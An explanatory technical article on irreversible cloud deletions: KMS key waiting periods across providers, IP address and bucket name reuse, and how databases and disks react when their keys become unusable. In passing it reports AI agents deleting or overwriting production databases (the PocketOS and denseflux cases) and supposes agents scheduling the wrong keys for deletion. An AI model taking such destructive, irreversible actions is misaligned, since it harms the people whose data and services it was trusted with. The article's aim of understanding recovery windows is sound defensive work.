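# Irreversible deletion of cloud keys, IP addresses and names: waiting periods, permanent loss and AI agents

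## What makes a deletion in the cloud irreversible?

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure rent out computers, storage and network resources, which customers create and delete by remote command. Most deletions cause little more than a delay. For instance, the owner of a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software, can keep a file listing its size, operating system and programs, and use it to build another machine that does the same work. An encryption key, network address or public name can't be replaced this way, because its value depends on being that exact key, address or name. A new key cannot decrypt data encrypted with the old one, and a business partner's firewall that admits only the old address will block the new one.

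A delete command may come from a person, a fixed script or an agent, which is a program that uses a language model to choose and issue commands or API calls (requests to a provider's programming interface) to carry out a task. AWS's *Release an Elastic IP address* shows that releasing a fixed address takes a single line with the command's name and the address's identifier. The interface checks the caller's credentials and permissions, and if they are valid, it carries out the request even if the request is a mistake.

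### Envelope encryption

Encryption turns readable data into ciphertext, which cannot be read without the right key. Many customers keep their most important keys in a key management service (KMS), a cloud service that stores them and uses them on request, so the keys never leave it in readable form. AWS holds its KMS keys in dedicated hardware modules, and customers must call the service to use them.

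A KMS key seldom encrypts the data directly, partly because the services accept only small inputs: at most 64 KiB per request at Google Cloud and less than 4 KB at AWS. The usual arrangement, envelope encryption, adds a second key, the data key. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* gives the steps. The customer's program generates a data key and encrypts the data with it. It then asks the KMS to encrypt the data key under the KMS key, and stores the encrypted data key next to the encrypted data. As formulas:

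ciphertext = Encrypt(data key, data)

encrypted data key = Encrypt(KMS key, data key)

To read the data again, the program sends the encrypted data key to the KMS, gets the readable data key back and decrypts the data with it. The KMS can also generate the data key, but according to AWS's *Generate data keys*, it does not store, manage or track data keys.

This arrangement is efficient because one KMS key can protect any number of data keys and the data itself never has to travel to the KMS, but it also concentrates the risk. On AWS, every encrypted disk has its own data key, which AWS stores in encrypted form with the disk. If fifty disks rely on one KMS key and someone deletes it, the fifty data keys can never be decrypted, and all the disks eventually become unreadable even though nobody changed the disks themselves.

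### Addresses, bucket names and DNS records

An IP address, such as 203.0.113.3, is a number that computers use to find one another on the internet. Cloud machines often have temporary ones, but a static IP address stays with the customer's account until the customer releases it. Other organisations can therefore put it on an allowlist, a list of addresses they accept traffic from.

A bucket is a container for files in a provider's storage service, and programs find it by its name. AWS's *Namespaces for general purpose buckets* explains that, by default, the name must be unique across all customers in a partition, which is a large group of AWS regions. If one company has a bucket called "invoices", no other company can create one with that name in the same partition.

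The Domain Name System (DNS) is the internet's directory. A DNS record links a memorable name, like shop.example.com, to an IP address or to another name, such as a bucket's. The domain's owner maintains the record, which usually stays in place when the thing it points to disappears.

### Two causes of permanent loss

A deleted key is gone because the provider has destroyed secret information. A 256-bit key is one of about 10^77 possible values, so no one will find it by guessing.

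Even a customer who kept a copy of the key material may be unable to recover from a mistaken deletion. AWS lets customers import key material that they generated themselves, and importing it again restores asymmetric keys (pairs with a public and a private half) and HMAC keys (which authenticate messages). It doesn't work for symmetric keys, which both encrypt and decrypt, because AWS binds metadata unique to each KMS key into every ciphertext. AWS warns that a new KMS key with identical material therefore cannot decrypt the old data. AWS's virtual disks accept only symmetric keys, so importing the material again cannot recover an encrypted disk.

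Deleting a key destroys a secret, but releasing an IP address or deleting a bucket returns the address or name to a shared pool, from which any customer can take it. The former owner loses it for good once another customer takes it. Unlike with keys, there is a further harm, because the new holder may receive what other people are still sending to the old one.

Giving up a cloud address or name can leave dangling references, which are DNS records, allowlist entries or lines of code that still point to it. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. The owner of foo.com shuts down the service at 1.2.3.4 and releases the address, but forgets to remove the DNS record. Foo.com's visitors are then sent to whoever gets 1.2.3.4 next.

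*Measuring and Mitigating the Risk of IP Reuse on Public Clouds* (2022) uses the term "cloud squatting" for attackers taking up cloud resources to exploit configuration that earlier tenants left behind. To test how much an attacker could collect, the researchers became ordinary tenants. They ran more than 3 million servers over 101 days, which received 1.5 million different IP addresses, according to Penn State. They sent no requests and waited for incoming traffic, some of it possibly intended for previous tenants. Someone who takes over an abandoned storage bucket's name can also receive requests meant for its previous owner. The security firm watchTowr took over about 150 abandoned buckets and received more than 8 million requests in two months, according to SANS NewsBites' *Abandoned AWS S3 Buckets Threaten Supply Chain* (2025).

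The cause of a loss also limits what a provider can do about it. Nobody can restore a destroyed key, so the provider can only postpone its destruction. A shared pool is a policy that the provider can change, as AWS did for buckets in March 2026. *Amazon S3 introduces account regional namespaces for general purpose buckets* (2026) announced names that contain the customer's account number and that no other account can ever create. A customer who deletes such a bucket can therefore always create it again under the same name.

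### Deadline, race and immediate losses

For somebody trying to undo a deletion, the cause matters less than the clock.

A **deadline loss** can be undone with certainty until a known time, but not afterwards. AWS KMS keys are the standard example. A request to delete a key starts a waiting period of 7 to 30 days (as of October 2026), during which the customer can cancel the deletion.

A **race loss** can be undone only while nobody else has taken the resource. An AWS customer who has released a static IP address can request the same address again, but AWS says only that this "might" succeed. The request fails if another account has the address or if recovering it would put the customer over their address quota.

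With an **immediate loss**, the provider offers no undo once the call succeeds. Until April 2026, the programming interface of Railway, a smaller hosting company, deleted storage volumes this way, which is how an agent wiped the production database of a customer called PocketOS. Railway's website, however, gave users 48 hours to reverse a volume deletion, as Abdelwahab acknowledges in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Deleting the same volume was therefore an immediate loss through the programming interface but a deadline loss through the website, so the class depends on the call as well as the resource.

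Current research on agents mostly classifies actions by reversibility without considering time. *POLAR* (2026), which proposes a check on agents' tool calls, starts from the definition in classical planning theory, where an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action irreversible if nothing compensates for it or if the compensation costs too much. It also assigns each task a "reversibility ratio" between 0 and 1, which it assumes depends on the agent's tools and is known before the task begins. A released IP address doesn't fit that scheme well, because whether its owner can get it back depends on what other customers do in the following hours or days, which no one knows in advance. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) has people record beforehand how reversible each tool call is, so that a program can look it up without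 consulting a model. For cloud deletions, such a record would need to include a time limit for recovery, or a warning that there isn't one.

### The condition for recovery

Physical security has had a rule for this sort of problem for decades. Schwartau writes it as P > D + R, meaning that a protective device must hold for longer than detection and response take together. In his example of a jewellery shop, the alarm and the police take 121 seconds in total, so a window that resists robbers for 120 seconds is too weak. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) traces the idea to 1999 and formalises it as a game between attacker and defender.

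The same inequality governs deletions, with the time for which undo remains possible in place of the strength of the glass. Let D be the time from the call until somebody notices that it was a mistake, R the time from then until the undo has gone through, and U the time for which undo remains possible. Recovery succeeds if

D + R < U.

U is zero for an immediate loss, so noticing the mistake after the call doesn't help. For a deadline loss, U is a fixed number. Suppose an agent schedules the wrong key for deletion, the team notices on the fifth day, and it takes three more days to identify the key and reach a colleague with permission to cancel. The data is lost if the waiting period is 7 days, but if it is 30 days, the team can cancel with about three weeks to spare.

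D is hard to estimate in practice. Farhang and Grossklags looked for discovery times in a public database of security incidents and found exact figures for only 150 cases of hacking or malware. The average was 198 days. Defenders had discovered about 23% of the intrusions within 20 days and 33% within 60. Mistaken deletions are probably noticed much sooner, because intruders hide, whereas a missing resource often breaks something. AWS also writes a log entry as soon as someone schedules a key for deletion, though this shortens D only if somebody reads it. If mistaken deletions did go unnoticed for as long as the intrusions, even a 30-day wait would save at most a third of them.

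For a race loss U is random, and the condition yields a probability:

chance of recovery = P(U > D + R).

Suppose, for illustration, that each day brings a 10% chance that another customer takes the address. An owner who tries to recover it after one day has a 90% chance of success. That chance falls to 73% after three days, 48% after a week and 23% after two weeks. There is no safe period at the start and no fixed deadline, so every hour of delay lowers the chance of recovery.

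Attackers can take over an abandoned name more easily than a released IP address. Anyone can request the exact bucket name they want, but providers assign addresses more or less at random from a large pool. To get a particular address, an attacker has to allocate and release addresses repeatedly until it turns up. Attackers therefore favor names. Frieß and colleagues followed cloud-hosted domains on 12 platforms for three years and found 20,904 hijacks of abandoned resources, none of them through an IP address.

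The study does not show that released addresses are safe. It detected hijacks by the malicious web content that appeared on the addresses, so it would miss a new holder who only monitors incoming traffic. The former owner also loses the chance to reclaim an address once it is assigned to another customer, even an innocent one.

### What "recoverable" can mean

People may mean different things when they say a deletion can be undone. The inequality above is about undo through the API, where the customer or the customer's agent sends another call and gets the same resource back. The provider documents this kind of undo, and a customer can plan around it.

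The provider's support staff may be able to do more, since providers keep copies for their own purposes, but a customer can't count on their help. Railway holds off-site "disaster backups" whether or not a customer has configured any, according to Abdelwahab. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reported that PocketOS at first understood its data to be beyond recovery, and that Railway then restored it. Another Railway customer, denseflux, described in *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error* how an agent overwrote a production database, and got an automated reply that the company offers no restoration "for user-initiated actions like this". The cases differ, since PocketOS lost a volume and made the news while denseflux had a database overwritten on a hobby plan, but neither customer could have known beforehand whether Railway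 would restore the data. Once the waiting period of a KMS key has run out, AWS rules out recovering the key itself. The exceptions it lists require the customer to still have either the primary key, from which the customer can recreate a deleted replica (a copy of the key in another region), or the original key material of an imported asymmetric or HMAC key.

Rebuilding from a copy only produces a substitute for what was deleted. A backup may also depend on a deleted key, in which case it is as unreadable as the original. AWS automatically encrypts snapshots of an encrypted disk, and it tells customers to check for snapshots as well as disks before deleting any key. As a precaution, customers using envelope encryption can have the same data key encrypted under two KMS keys, without re-encrypting the data, so that either KMS key is enough to read it.

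A company that loses a name or an address can copy its files into a bucket with a new name, or move its service to a new address, in an afternoon. The harder part is finding and correcting every reference to the old one. This takes minutes if the only reference is the company's own DNS record, but if forty business partners have the old address on their allowlists, the company depends on forty other IT departments. The deletion then starts to look "irreversible" as *Revisable by Design* uses the word, meaning that the cost of compensation is prohibitive.

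## What happens after a cloud encryption key is scheduled for deletion?

AWS and Google Cloud customers can only schedule an encryption key for deletion, not destroy it immediately, except for one kind of imported key at Google. Until the scheduled date, the key still exists but can't be used, and a single API call can cancel the deletion.

### Deleting a key at AWS

The ScheduleKeyDeletion call takes the key's identifier and an optional waiting period of 7 to 30 days. According to AWS's *schedule_key_deletion*, the default is 30 days. The sample request on the same page sets the period to 7 days, so anyone who copies it has 23 fewer days to notice a mistake. Customers can't delete keys that AWS manages for them.

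AWS replies with the date after which it will delete the key. It may delete the key up to 24 hours later than scheduled, and the customer can find the exact time by calling DescribeKey. AWS doesn't promise those extra hours, so a team can't rely on them.

The key enters the "Pending deletion" state and almost at once can no longer encrypt or decrypt anything, generate data keys or sign messages. A mistaken deletion therefore tends to cause errors soon after the call, weeks before anything is lost for good. This keeps D short in the condition for recovery, D + R < U, except where a program or disk already holds a readable copy of its data key and doesn't need to call the KMS.

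According to a table from AWS, some calls still work on a key that is pending deletion. The customer can edit the key's policy, the document that lists who may do what with the key. If the only person allowed to cancel the deletion is on holiday, an administrator who can edit the policy can give a colleague that permission. The customer can also move an alias, a label that programs use in place of the key's identifier, from the pending key to a working one. Programs that use the alias can then encrypt new data again, but the old data stays unreadable until somebody restores the old key.

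A ScheduleKeyDeletion call fails if the key is already scheduled for deletion, so anyone who wants to shorten a 30-day wait to 7 days has to cancel the deletion and schedule it again. Cancelling requires a separate permission, according to AWS's *cancel_key_deletion*.

### Cancelling the deletion

To save the key, the customer calls CancelKeyDeletion before the waiting period ends. AWS's *Cancel key deletion* explains that the key's state then changes to "Disabled" and that the customer must call EnableKey before using it again. Cancelling the deletion preserves the data, but the outage continues until the key is enabled.

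The extra step helps a team that doesn't yet know what a key is for. A disabled key has no deletion deadline, so the team can cancel the deletion and then investigate while programs still can't use the key. The team in the earlier example, which took three days to respond and lost its data, could have saved time by cancelling every pending deletion before identifying the key.

If nobody cancels the request, AWS deletes the key, its aliases and all related metadata when the waiting period ends, and records the deletion in the customer's log.

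### Destroying a key version at Google Cloud

Google Cloud divides a key into versions, each with its own key material. Rotating a key adds a version with new material. The destroy call described in Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* acts on only one version, so destroying all the material in a key with twelve versions takes twelve calls. The key's name and the destroyed versions' numbers remain on record.

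How quickly a customer notices a mistake depends on which version of the key was scheduled for destruction. Google Cloud's *Key version states* explains that one version of a symmetric key, the primary version, encrypts all new data, while any enabled version can decrypt the data it encrypted earlier. If someone schedules the primary version for destruction, attempts to encrypt new data fail, and the owner will probably hear about it the same day. Suppose instead that someone tidying up old versions schedules version 3 of a key whose primary version is 9. New data is still encrypted normally, and nothing fails until a program tries to read data that version 3 encrypted, perhaps years earlier.

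Google's waiting period is 30 days by default. Customers can choose anything from 24 hours to 120 days when they create a key (import-only keys can have no wait at all), but they can't change the setting later. A destruction request therefore can't change the wait. At AWS, a careless request can reduce it from 30 days to 7, unless a policy forbids this. However, if the creator of a Google key chose 24 hours, its owner has only 24 hours to notice a mistaken request and reverse it.

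Some older keys may well have this short setting, because 24 hours used to be Google's default. Google Cloud's *Cloud KMS release notes* record that the default for new keys became 30 days on 1 February 2024. Google also moved existing keys from the old default to the new one, unless their owners opted out by 1 May 2024. Some sample code in Google's current instructions still has a comment that a key can be restored within 24 hours. Looking up the setting of each important key is safer than relying on the general rule.

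During the waiting period, the customer can undo the request by calling RestoreCryptoKeyVersion. As with AWS, the restored version stays disabled until the customer enables it. Destroying and restoring need separate permissions, though Google's standard administrator role for the service includes both.

Google also has an operation called deletion, which became generally available in March 2026 and is easy to confuse with destruction. Deletion removes a key or version from the customer's lists. According to Google Cloud's *Delete Cloud KMS resources*, a customer can delete a version only if Google has already destroyed its key material or if its import or generation failed. A customer can delete a whole key only after deleting all its versions. Customers therefore can't use deletion to skip the waiting period. Deletion is also irreversible, and the customer can never reuse the deleted key's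 name in that project.

### The 45 days after destruction

When the waiting period ends, the version's state changes to "Destroyed", which means that Google has started to remove the key material from its active systems. Google commits to removing it from those systems and from its backups within 45 days, so copies can remain until then. With the default 30-day waiting period, the customer can restore a version scheduled for destruction on day 0 only until day 30, and the last copy is gone by day 75.

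During these 45 days, the customer can restore a version from the "Destroyed" state only if they originally imported the key material and can supply it again. For any other key, the customer can't recover the material, even if a copy still exists in one of Google's backups.

The limit is meant for customers who destroy a key on purpose, so that nobody can read the data again, and who need to know when the last copy of the key will be gone. *Built-in transparency, automation, and interoperability for Cloud KMS* (Galiette and Shah, 2021) announced that Google was reducing the limit from 180 days to 45, and presented the change as an additional assurance for these customers. Google can offer both a long waiting period, which protects against mistakes, and a short removal period, which protects against disclosure, because the customer loses access before the removal begins.

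### Waiting periods at other providers

Other providers have a waiting period too, though its length varies. Oracle's *Deleting a Key* gives the same range and default as AWS. Oracle also recommends backing up the key before scheduling its deletion. A customer who does so can restore the key and recover the data even after the waiting period ends.

Alibaba Cloud allows much longer waits. The API described in Alibaba Cloud's *ScheduleKeyDeletion* has no default waiting period, so the caller must specify one between 7 and 366 days. The website defaults to 366 days.

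By default, Yandex Cloud destroys a whole key sooner than a single key version. Yandex Cloud's *Key Management Service API, gRPC* gives a default waiting period of 7 days for destroying a single version, which the caller can change. Deleting a whole key schedules all its versions for destruction in 72 hours, according to Yandex Cloud.

The table shows the rules as of October 2026.

| Provider | What one call removes | Waiting period | Default | Who sets the period |
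|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | A whole key | 7 to 30 days | 30 days | Whoever requests the deletion |
| Google Cloud | One key version | 24 hours to 120 days | 30 days | Whoever creates the key |
| Oracle | A whole key | 7 to 30 days | 30 days | Whoever requests the deletion |
| Alibaba Cloud | A whole key | 7 to 366 days | None through the programming interface, 366 days on the website | Whoever requests the deletion |
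| Yandex Cloud, single version | One key version | Chosen in the request | 7 days | Whoever requests the destruction |
| Yandex Cloud, whole key | A key and all its versions | 72 hours | 72 hours | The provider |

### Why providers impose a delay

The delay matters partly because AWS can't tell a customer, before deleting a key, how much data the key still protects. KMS neither stores ciphertexts nor counts how many a key has produced. With envelope encryption, the customer's own programs can store the encrypted data anywhere, such as on a laptop or with another cloud provider.

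Customers can try to reconstruct the list from the key's past use. AWS logs every request to the KMS, but customers who haven't arranged to keep the logs for longer can search only the last 90 days. Since 23 April 2026, AWS in most regions has also recorded when each key was last used. This record covers only the most recent successful operation, and an empty record for an older key may just mean that nobody has used the key since tracking began.

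Even a complete history of requests would miss some activity that depends on the key. AWS's *Determine past usage of a KMS key* warns that the history can't include anything a program does without calling the KMS, such as decrypting files with a data key it already has. Past use is also a poor guide to future need. A company may not have used a key for two years but still need it to open an archive for an auditor or restore a backup after a disaster.

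Google can tell its customers somewhat more, because it tracks which resources in its own services a key protects. But it warns that this check and the others it recommends can't guarantee that a key version is no longer needed.

The waiting period partly makes up for the missing list. The provider turns the key off, so programs that need it fail while the customer can still cancel the deletion. This reveals only the programs that try to use the key before the deadline. Suppose a company runs a report every 91 days, and someone schedules the report's key for deletion at a random point in that cycle. The chance that the report runs and fails during the waiting period is 8% if the period is 7 days, 33% if it is 30 days, and 100% if it is 120 days, Google's maximum. For a yearly task, the chance is 8% with a 30-day wait and 33% with a 120-day wait. The chance of saving the key is lower than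 these figures, because a failure on the last day leaves almost no time to cancel.

Both providers therefore recommend disabling a key before scheduling its deletion. Programs can't encrypt or decrypt with a disabled key either, so disabling it is much the same test of whether they still need it, but the customer can enable the key again at any time. For a quarterly process, Google advises keeping the key version disabled until the process has run successfully without it. The customer can make the test long enough to cover the least frequent task, and still has the provider's waiting period afterward in case the test missed something.

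### Multi-Region keys

Companies that run a service in several AWS regions can use a multi-Region key. It consists of a primary key in one region and replicas in others. They all share the same key material, so each can decrypt data that another encrypted.

A customer can schedule the primary key for deletion at any time, but AWS won't delete it while a replica exists. The primary stops working and enters a separate state, "Pending replica deletion", which can last indefinitely. AWS's reply contains no deletion date because the date isn't known yet. The waiting period starts only when AWS has deleted the last replica, not when that replica is scheduled for deletion.

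For example, suppose that on 1 March someone schedules the only replica for deletion in 30 days and the primary for deletion in 7. The replica is deleted on 31 March. The primary's seven days begin only then, so it is deleted on 7 April rather than 8 March. Because the two periods can't overlap, deleting every copy of a multi-Region key takes at least 14 days, twice the minimum for an ordinary key.

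A customer can recreate a lost replica from the primary key for as long as the primary exists, but the primary must be enabled. If it is also scheduled for deletion, the customer first has to cancel that deletion and enable the key.

A company that wants to leave the primary key's region but keep the replicas elsewhere can make one of the replicas the new primary. The old primary then becomes a replica, which the company can delete separately.

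### Asymmetric keys

The private half of an asymmetric key stays in AWS KMS, but the owner can give the public half to anyone, who can then encrypt messages that only the private half can decrypt. When someone schedules the key for deletion, the private half stops working, but AWS can't control copies of the public half outside the service.

Suppose an insurer builds its public key into an app that customers use to send medical documents, and somebody then schedules the key for deletion. The app keeps encrypting documents without error, but the insurer can't open them. If the insurer cancels the deletion in time, it can read them all. Otherwise, it loses the encrypted documents it had already received, plus every document customers send until it replaces the key in the app. The loss keeps growing after the deletion, whereas with a symmetric key it is limited to data that existed when the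 key stopped working.

Encrypting with a copy of the public key is also harder to notice. AWS suggests setting an alarm that goes off when someone tries to use a key that is pending deletion, but this encryption doesn't involve AWS, so it can't set off the alarm. An attempt by the insurer to decrypt a document would, but only before the waiting period ends. AWS advises customers to check their logs to see whether anyone has downloaded the public key, and to consider disabling the key instead of deleting it. Disabling doesn't stop people from sending unreadable messages, but the owner can still recover them later.

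Deleting a key that only signs documents carries less risk. The owner can no longer create signatures with it, but anyone with a copy of the public half can still verify the old ones. Google Cloud customers can't download the public half after the key is destroyed, so they should save a copy first.

### Keys held outside the KMS

AWS customers can also keep the material for a KMS key in a CloudHSM cluster, which is a group of hardware modules they control, or in a key manager outside AWS, connected through an external key store. Deleting the KMS key doesn't necessarily delete this material. When the waiting period ends, AWS tries to delete the material from the CloudHSM cluster, but this may fail if the cluster is disconnected, and AWS doesn't remove copies from the cluster's backups. It also doesn't delete keys in an external key manager.

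AWS warns that deleting such a key by mistake still causes data loss, because the surviving key material can't decrypt the old ciphertexts on its own. Nor can the customer recreate a KMS key in an external key store by creating a new one with the same material. A customer who wanted the key destroyed has more work to do, because they must delete the leftover material from the cluster and its backups themselves.

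If a customer manages an external key by hand, destroying the key version at Google does not affect the external key. If Google coordinates the key with the external manager, Google destroys its own version first and then sends the manager a request to destroy the external key. In both cases, the customer can no longer decrypt data with the destroyed version.

Someone can also mistakenly delete the key material in the CloudHSM cluster or the external key manager. AWS doesn't change the state of the KMS key when this happens, so the key can still appear as "Enabled" while every attempt to use it fails. Since nobody has called ScheduleKeyDeletion, there is no waiting period and no deletion to cancel. Whether the customer can recover the key depends on the backups and deletion rules of the system that held it.

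## What happens to the encrypted data during the waiting period?

A customer can cancel a key's deletion until the last day of the waiting period, but the disks, databases and tables that depend on the key can stop working at different times. Many databases stop within minutes or hours, and after a week some of them can't be restarted even if the customer restores the key. An attached disk may appear to work normally until after the key is gone.

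### Attached disks

Amazon Elastic Block Store (EBS) provides virtual disks for AWS's virtual machines. When a customer attaches an encrypted disk to a machine, AWS uses the KMS key to decrypt the disk's data key. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* explains that the data key then stays in the server's Nitro hardware, which encrypts everything that passes between the machine and the disk. AWS doesn't need the KMS key again while the disk is attached.

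If someone schedules the KMS key for deletion, programs can still read and save files on the attached disk without errors. But when somebody detaches the disk, AWS removes the data key from the hardware. To attach the disk again, AWS needs the KMS key to decrypt the stored copy of the data key, and this fails once the deletion is scheduled. The customer can fix this by cancelling the deletion and enabling the key, but only before the waiting period ends.

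AWS notifies the customer when a disk fails to attach because its key is unusable, but this notice comes too late if the disk stays attached throughout the waiting period. Unless somebody monitors the key itself, D in the condition for recovery depends on when the disk is next detached, and a server can run for months without its disk being detached.

If a disk is still attached when AWS deletes its key, the machine can still read every file because the hardware holds the data key. The owner can copy the files to a new disk under a different key, but a snapshot of the old disk would be useless because it also depends on the deleted key. The data is lost once the disk is detached, which a hardware fault could cause at any time.

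Google's virtual machines behave similarly. Google Cloud's *Protect resources with Cloud KMS keys* says that a machine can't boot if any of its disks has a disabled or destroyed key. Customers can also choose to have a running machine shut down within 7 hours of losing a key. They then notice the problem on the first day, when there is still plenty of time to restore the key. After enabling the key again, the customer has to restart the machine by hand.

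### Amazon RDS and Aurora databases

Amazon Relational Database Service (RDS) runs databases for customers. AWS's *Encrypting Amazon RDS resources* states that a database with automated backups stops two hours after RDS detects that it has lost access to the key. The database then stays recoverable for seven days, during which the customer can enable the key and restart the database. AWS's *How do I resolve an Amazon RDS instance or Aurora cluster* adds that if the key is scheduled for deletion, the customer must cancel the deletion first.

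After seven days the database enters a terminal state. Enabling the key no longer brings it back, and the customer can only restore the data from a snapshot or backup into a new database. With a 30-day waiting period, the customer can still cancel the key's deletion during the remaining 23 days or so, but can't restart the database.

Data may still be recoverable after a database enters the terminal state. RDS tries to take a final snapshot at that point, including anything written since the last automated backup, even after the key became inaccessible. Restoring the snapshot requires the original database's key, so the customer must enable that key first. AWS says the data can't be recovered once the key is deleted. The customer therefore has about a week to restart an RDS database and longer, until the key's waiting period ends, to restore it from the snapshot.

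A database with read replicas (copies that share the work of answering queries) doesn't get the week, because it can't be stopped. It and its replicas go straight to the terminal state, which AWS says happens two hours after the key becomes inaccessible. Companies tend to add replicas to their busiest databases, so they may be unable to restart the databases they most need back quickly. A database also becomes terminal early if RDS has to do something that requires the key, such as replacing the underlying host or enlarging the storage.

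A database with backups turned off behaves more like the attached disk. It keeps running until RDS detaches its storage from the host, for instance during a modification or a recovery. Its owner gets less warning than the owner of a database with backups, and can restore it only from the final snapshot, if RDS manages to take one.

Aurora is AWS's own database system, in which several instances share storage as a cluster. According to AWS's *Encrypting Amazon Aurora resources*, clusters are recoverable for the same seven days, though the document doesn't specify a delay before the cluster stops. Clusters with read replicas in other regions skip the recoverable state. RDS takes no final snapshot of Aurora clusters, so their owners depend on the clusters' own backups. DocumentDB, AWS's database for JSON-like documents, also allows seven days, according to AWS's *Encrypting Amazon DocumentDB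 data at rest*, but clusters that belong to a global cluster become terminal as soon as DocumentDB detects the loss.

Deleting a key can also stop a database in somebody else's account. Suppose a parent company shares a database snapshot and its key with a subsidiary, which creates its own database from the snapshot without choosing a new key, so the database still depends on the parent company's key. If an agent at the parent company schedules that key for deletion, the subsidiary's database stops, and its staff may not have permission to cancel the deletion. They have seven days to find someone at the parent company who can. AWS recommends choosing a different key when copying the snapshot, which prevents this.

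### DynamoDB, Azure SQL and Cloud SQL

DynamoDB, another AWS database service, stores data in tables. A table becomes inaccessible if someone disables its key or schedules the key for deletion, and DynamoDB emails the customer as soon as it detects this, according to AWS's *DynamoDB encryption at rest*. If the key stays inaccessible for more than seven days, DynamoDB makes a backup and archives the table. The customer can restore the backup to a new table if the last key used for the original is enabled. To give the new table the old name, the customer must first delete the original, according to AWS's *ArchivalSummary*.

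The seven days start when DynamoDB detects that the key is inaccessible. AWS's *inaccessibleEncryptionDateTime* explains that DynamoDB clears the recorded date if the key becomes accessible again, so a later interruption starts a new count. Global tables, which DynamoDB copies between regions, have a shorter limit. Twenty hours after detecting that a replica's key is inaccessible, DynamoDB removes the replica from the group and stops copying data to and from it, but doesn't delete it.

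Azure SQL, Microsoft's database service, reacts much faster. Microsoft's *Azure SQL transparent data encryption with customer-managed key* says that a database protected with a customer's own key starts refusing all connections within 10 minutes of losing access to that key. Microsoft gives two different times for the database's state to change to "Inaccessible", up to 10 minutes in one place and 30 minutes in another.

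If access returns within 30 minutes, the database recovers automatically in the following hour. If it takes longer, the customer has to recover the database through Azure's website, which can take a long time for a large database. A database recovered this way also loses many of its settings, including its point-in-time restore history, which lets the customer return the database to an earlier moment. If an agent had damaged some rows in the morning and deleted the key in the afternoon, the customer could recover the key and the database and still be unable to go back to the undamaged version.

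An Azure SQL database can become inaccessible when someone deletes its key, changes the firewall rules of the vault that holds the key, or deletes the identity the server uses to read it. Microsoft allows more time for network faults, waiting 24 hours before it tries to make the database inaccessible. While a database is inaccessible, Azure allows no action on it except deletion, so anyone trying one command after another to repair it could end up deleting it.

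Google's Cloud SQL needs less work from the customer. It suspends a database that can't access its key and resumes it automatically when access returns, according to Google Cloud's *About customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)*.

### Bigtable deletes data after 30 days

Google Cloud warns that destroying a key can, in some cases, cause encrypted resources to be permanently deleted. According to Google Cloud's *Customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)*, Bigtable (Google's database for very large tables) automatically deletes instances, clusters, tables and backups if a customer's action has made their key inaccessible for more than 30 consecutive days.

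Bigtable can take up to 4 hours to detect that a key has been disabled or destroyed. It then disables the instance's clusters one at a time. For several hours, some requests may succeed while others fail. If the customer enables the key again before the 30 days are up, access returns automatically.

A longer waiting period doesn't protect data in Bigtable. If a customer has chosen Google's maximum of 120 days and someone schedules the key for destruction, Bigtable still deletes the data soon after day 30. The customer can restore the key for about another 90 days, but that won't bring the data back. Bigtable also deletes its backups, because they depend on the same key and fall under the same rule.

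Disabling the key has the same effect as scheduling its destruction, which complicates the usual advice to disable a key first and wait. A team that disables a key for three months to see whether a quarterly process still needs it would lose any Bigtable data the key protects after the first month. Before disabling a key, the customer has to check whether it protects any Bigtable data and copy that data elsewhere, because a Bigtable cluster can't be switched to a different key.

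The deadlines for the AWS databases also keep running while a key is disabled. Cancelling a deletion leaves an AWS key disabled, so a team that cancels on day 5 and enables the key on day 9 has missed the deadline for restarting an RDS database. The team can leave the key disabled while it investigates if only its own programs use the key, but if a managed database depends on the key, the team should enable it as soon as it has cancelled the deletion.

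### Backups that depend on an old key

Deleting an old key can make backups unreadable without causing an outage. According to AWS, when a customer changes a DynamoDB table's key, existing on-demand backups stay encrypted with the old one. Azure SQL works the same way, and Microsoft tells customers to keep every key they have used until no backup depends on it.

Suppose a company moves a database to a new key in January, and an agent tidying up unused keys schedules the old one for deletion in March. The database no longer uses the old key, so it keeps running and no service reports a problem. When the waiting period ends, every backup made before the move becomes unreadable, and the company finds out when it tries to restore one.

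The table gives each service's limits as of October 2026, assuming that the key stays inaccessible.

| Service | First effect | Limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon EBS, attached disk | None | Next detachment | The disk can't be attached without the key |
| Amazon RDS, with backups | Stops 2 hours after detection | 7 days | Restore from a snapshot or backup only |
| Amazon RDS, with read replicas | Becomes terminal | 2 hours | Restore from a snapshot or backup only |
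| Aurora | Stops | 7 days | Restore from a backup only |
| DocumentDB | Becomes inaccessible | 7 days | Restore from a backup only |
| DynamoDB table | Becomes inaccessible | 7 days | Archived, with an automatic backup |
| DynamoDB global table replica | Becomes inaccessible | 20 hours | Replication stops |
| Azure SQL | Refuses connections within 10 minutes | 30 minutes | Manual recovery, with loss of settings |
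| Google virtual machine | None, or shutdown within 7 hours if chosen | Next boot | The machine can't start without the key |
| Bigtable | Clusters become disabled over several hours | 30 days | Data and backups deleted |

In every row except Bigtable's, the customer can still get the data back after the limit, provided the key still exists.

### One key, one database and one disk

Suppose that at 9:00 on 1 June, an agent schedules an AWS key for deletion in 30 days. The key protects one RDS database that has backups but no replicas, and one EBS disk attached to a running machine.

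RDS soon detects that it can't use the key, and the database stops at about 11:00, but the disk keeps working. On 8 June the seven days run out, the database enters the terminal state and RDS takes a final snapshot. On 11 June, day 10, somebody traces the outage to the key, cancels the deletion and enables the key.

The disk is intact, and the company can detach and reattach it as usual. The database can't be restarted, so the company restores the final snapshot to a new database and connects its programs to that. This works because cancelling the deletion preserved the original key, which is the only one that can decrypt the snapshot. The new database contains everything written before the old one stopped, but nothing from the ten days of outage. The disk may have changed during those days, so the company must also check that the files on it still match the records in the database.

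The database's failure also helped to save the disk, because it caused an outage that the company investigated. If the key had protected only the disk, nothing would have stopped on 1 June.

If nobody cancels, the waiting period ends at 9:00 on 1 July, and AWS deletes the key within the next 24 hours. The final snapshot is still in the company's account, and AWS still charges for storing it, but nobody can restore it or the database's other backups. The disk still works on the morning of 2 July, day 31, and the machine can read every file on it.

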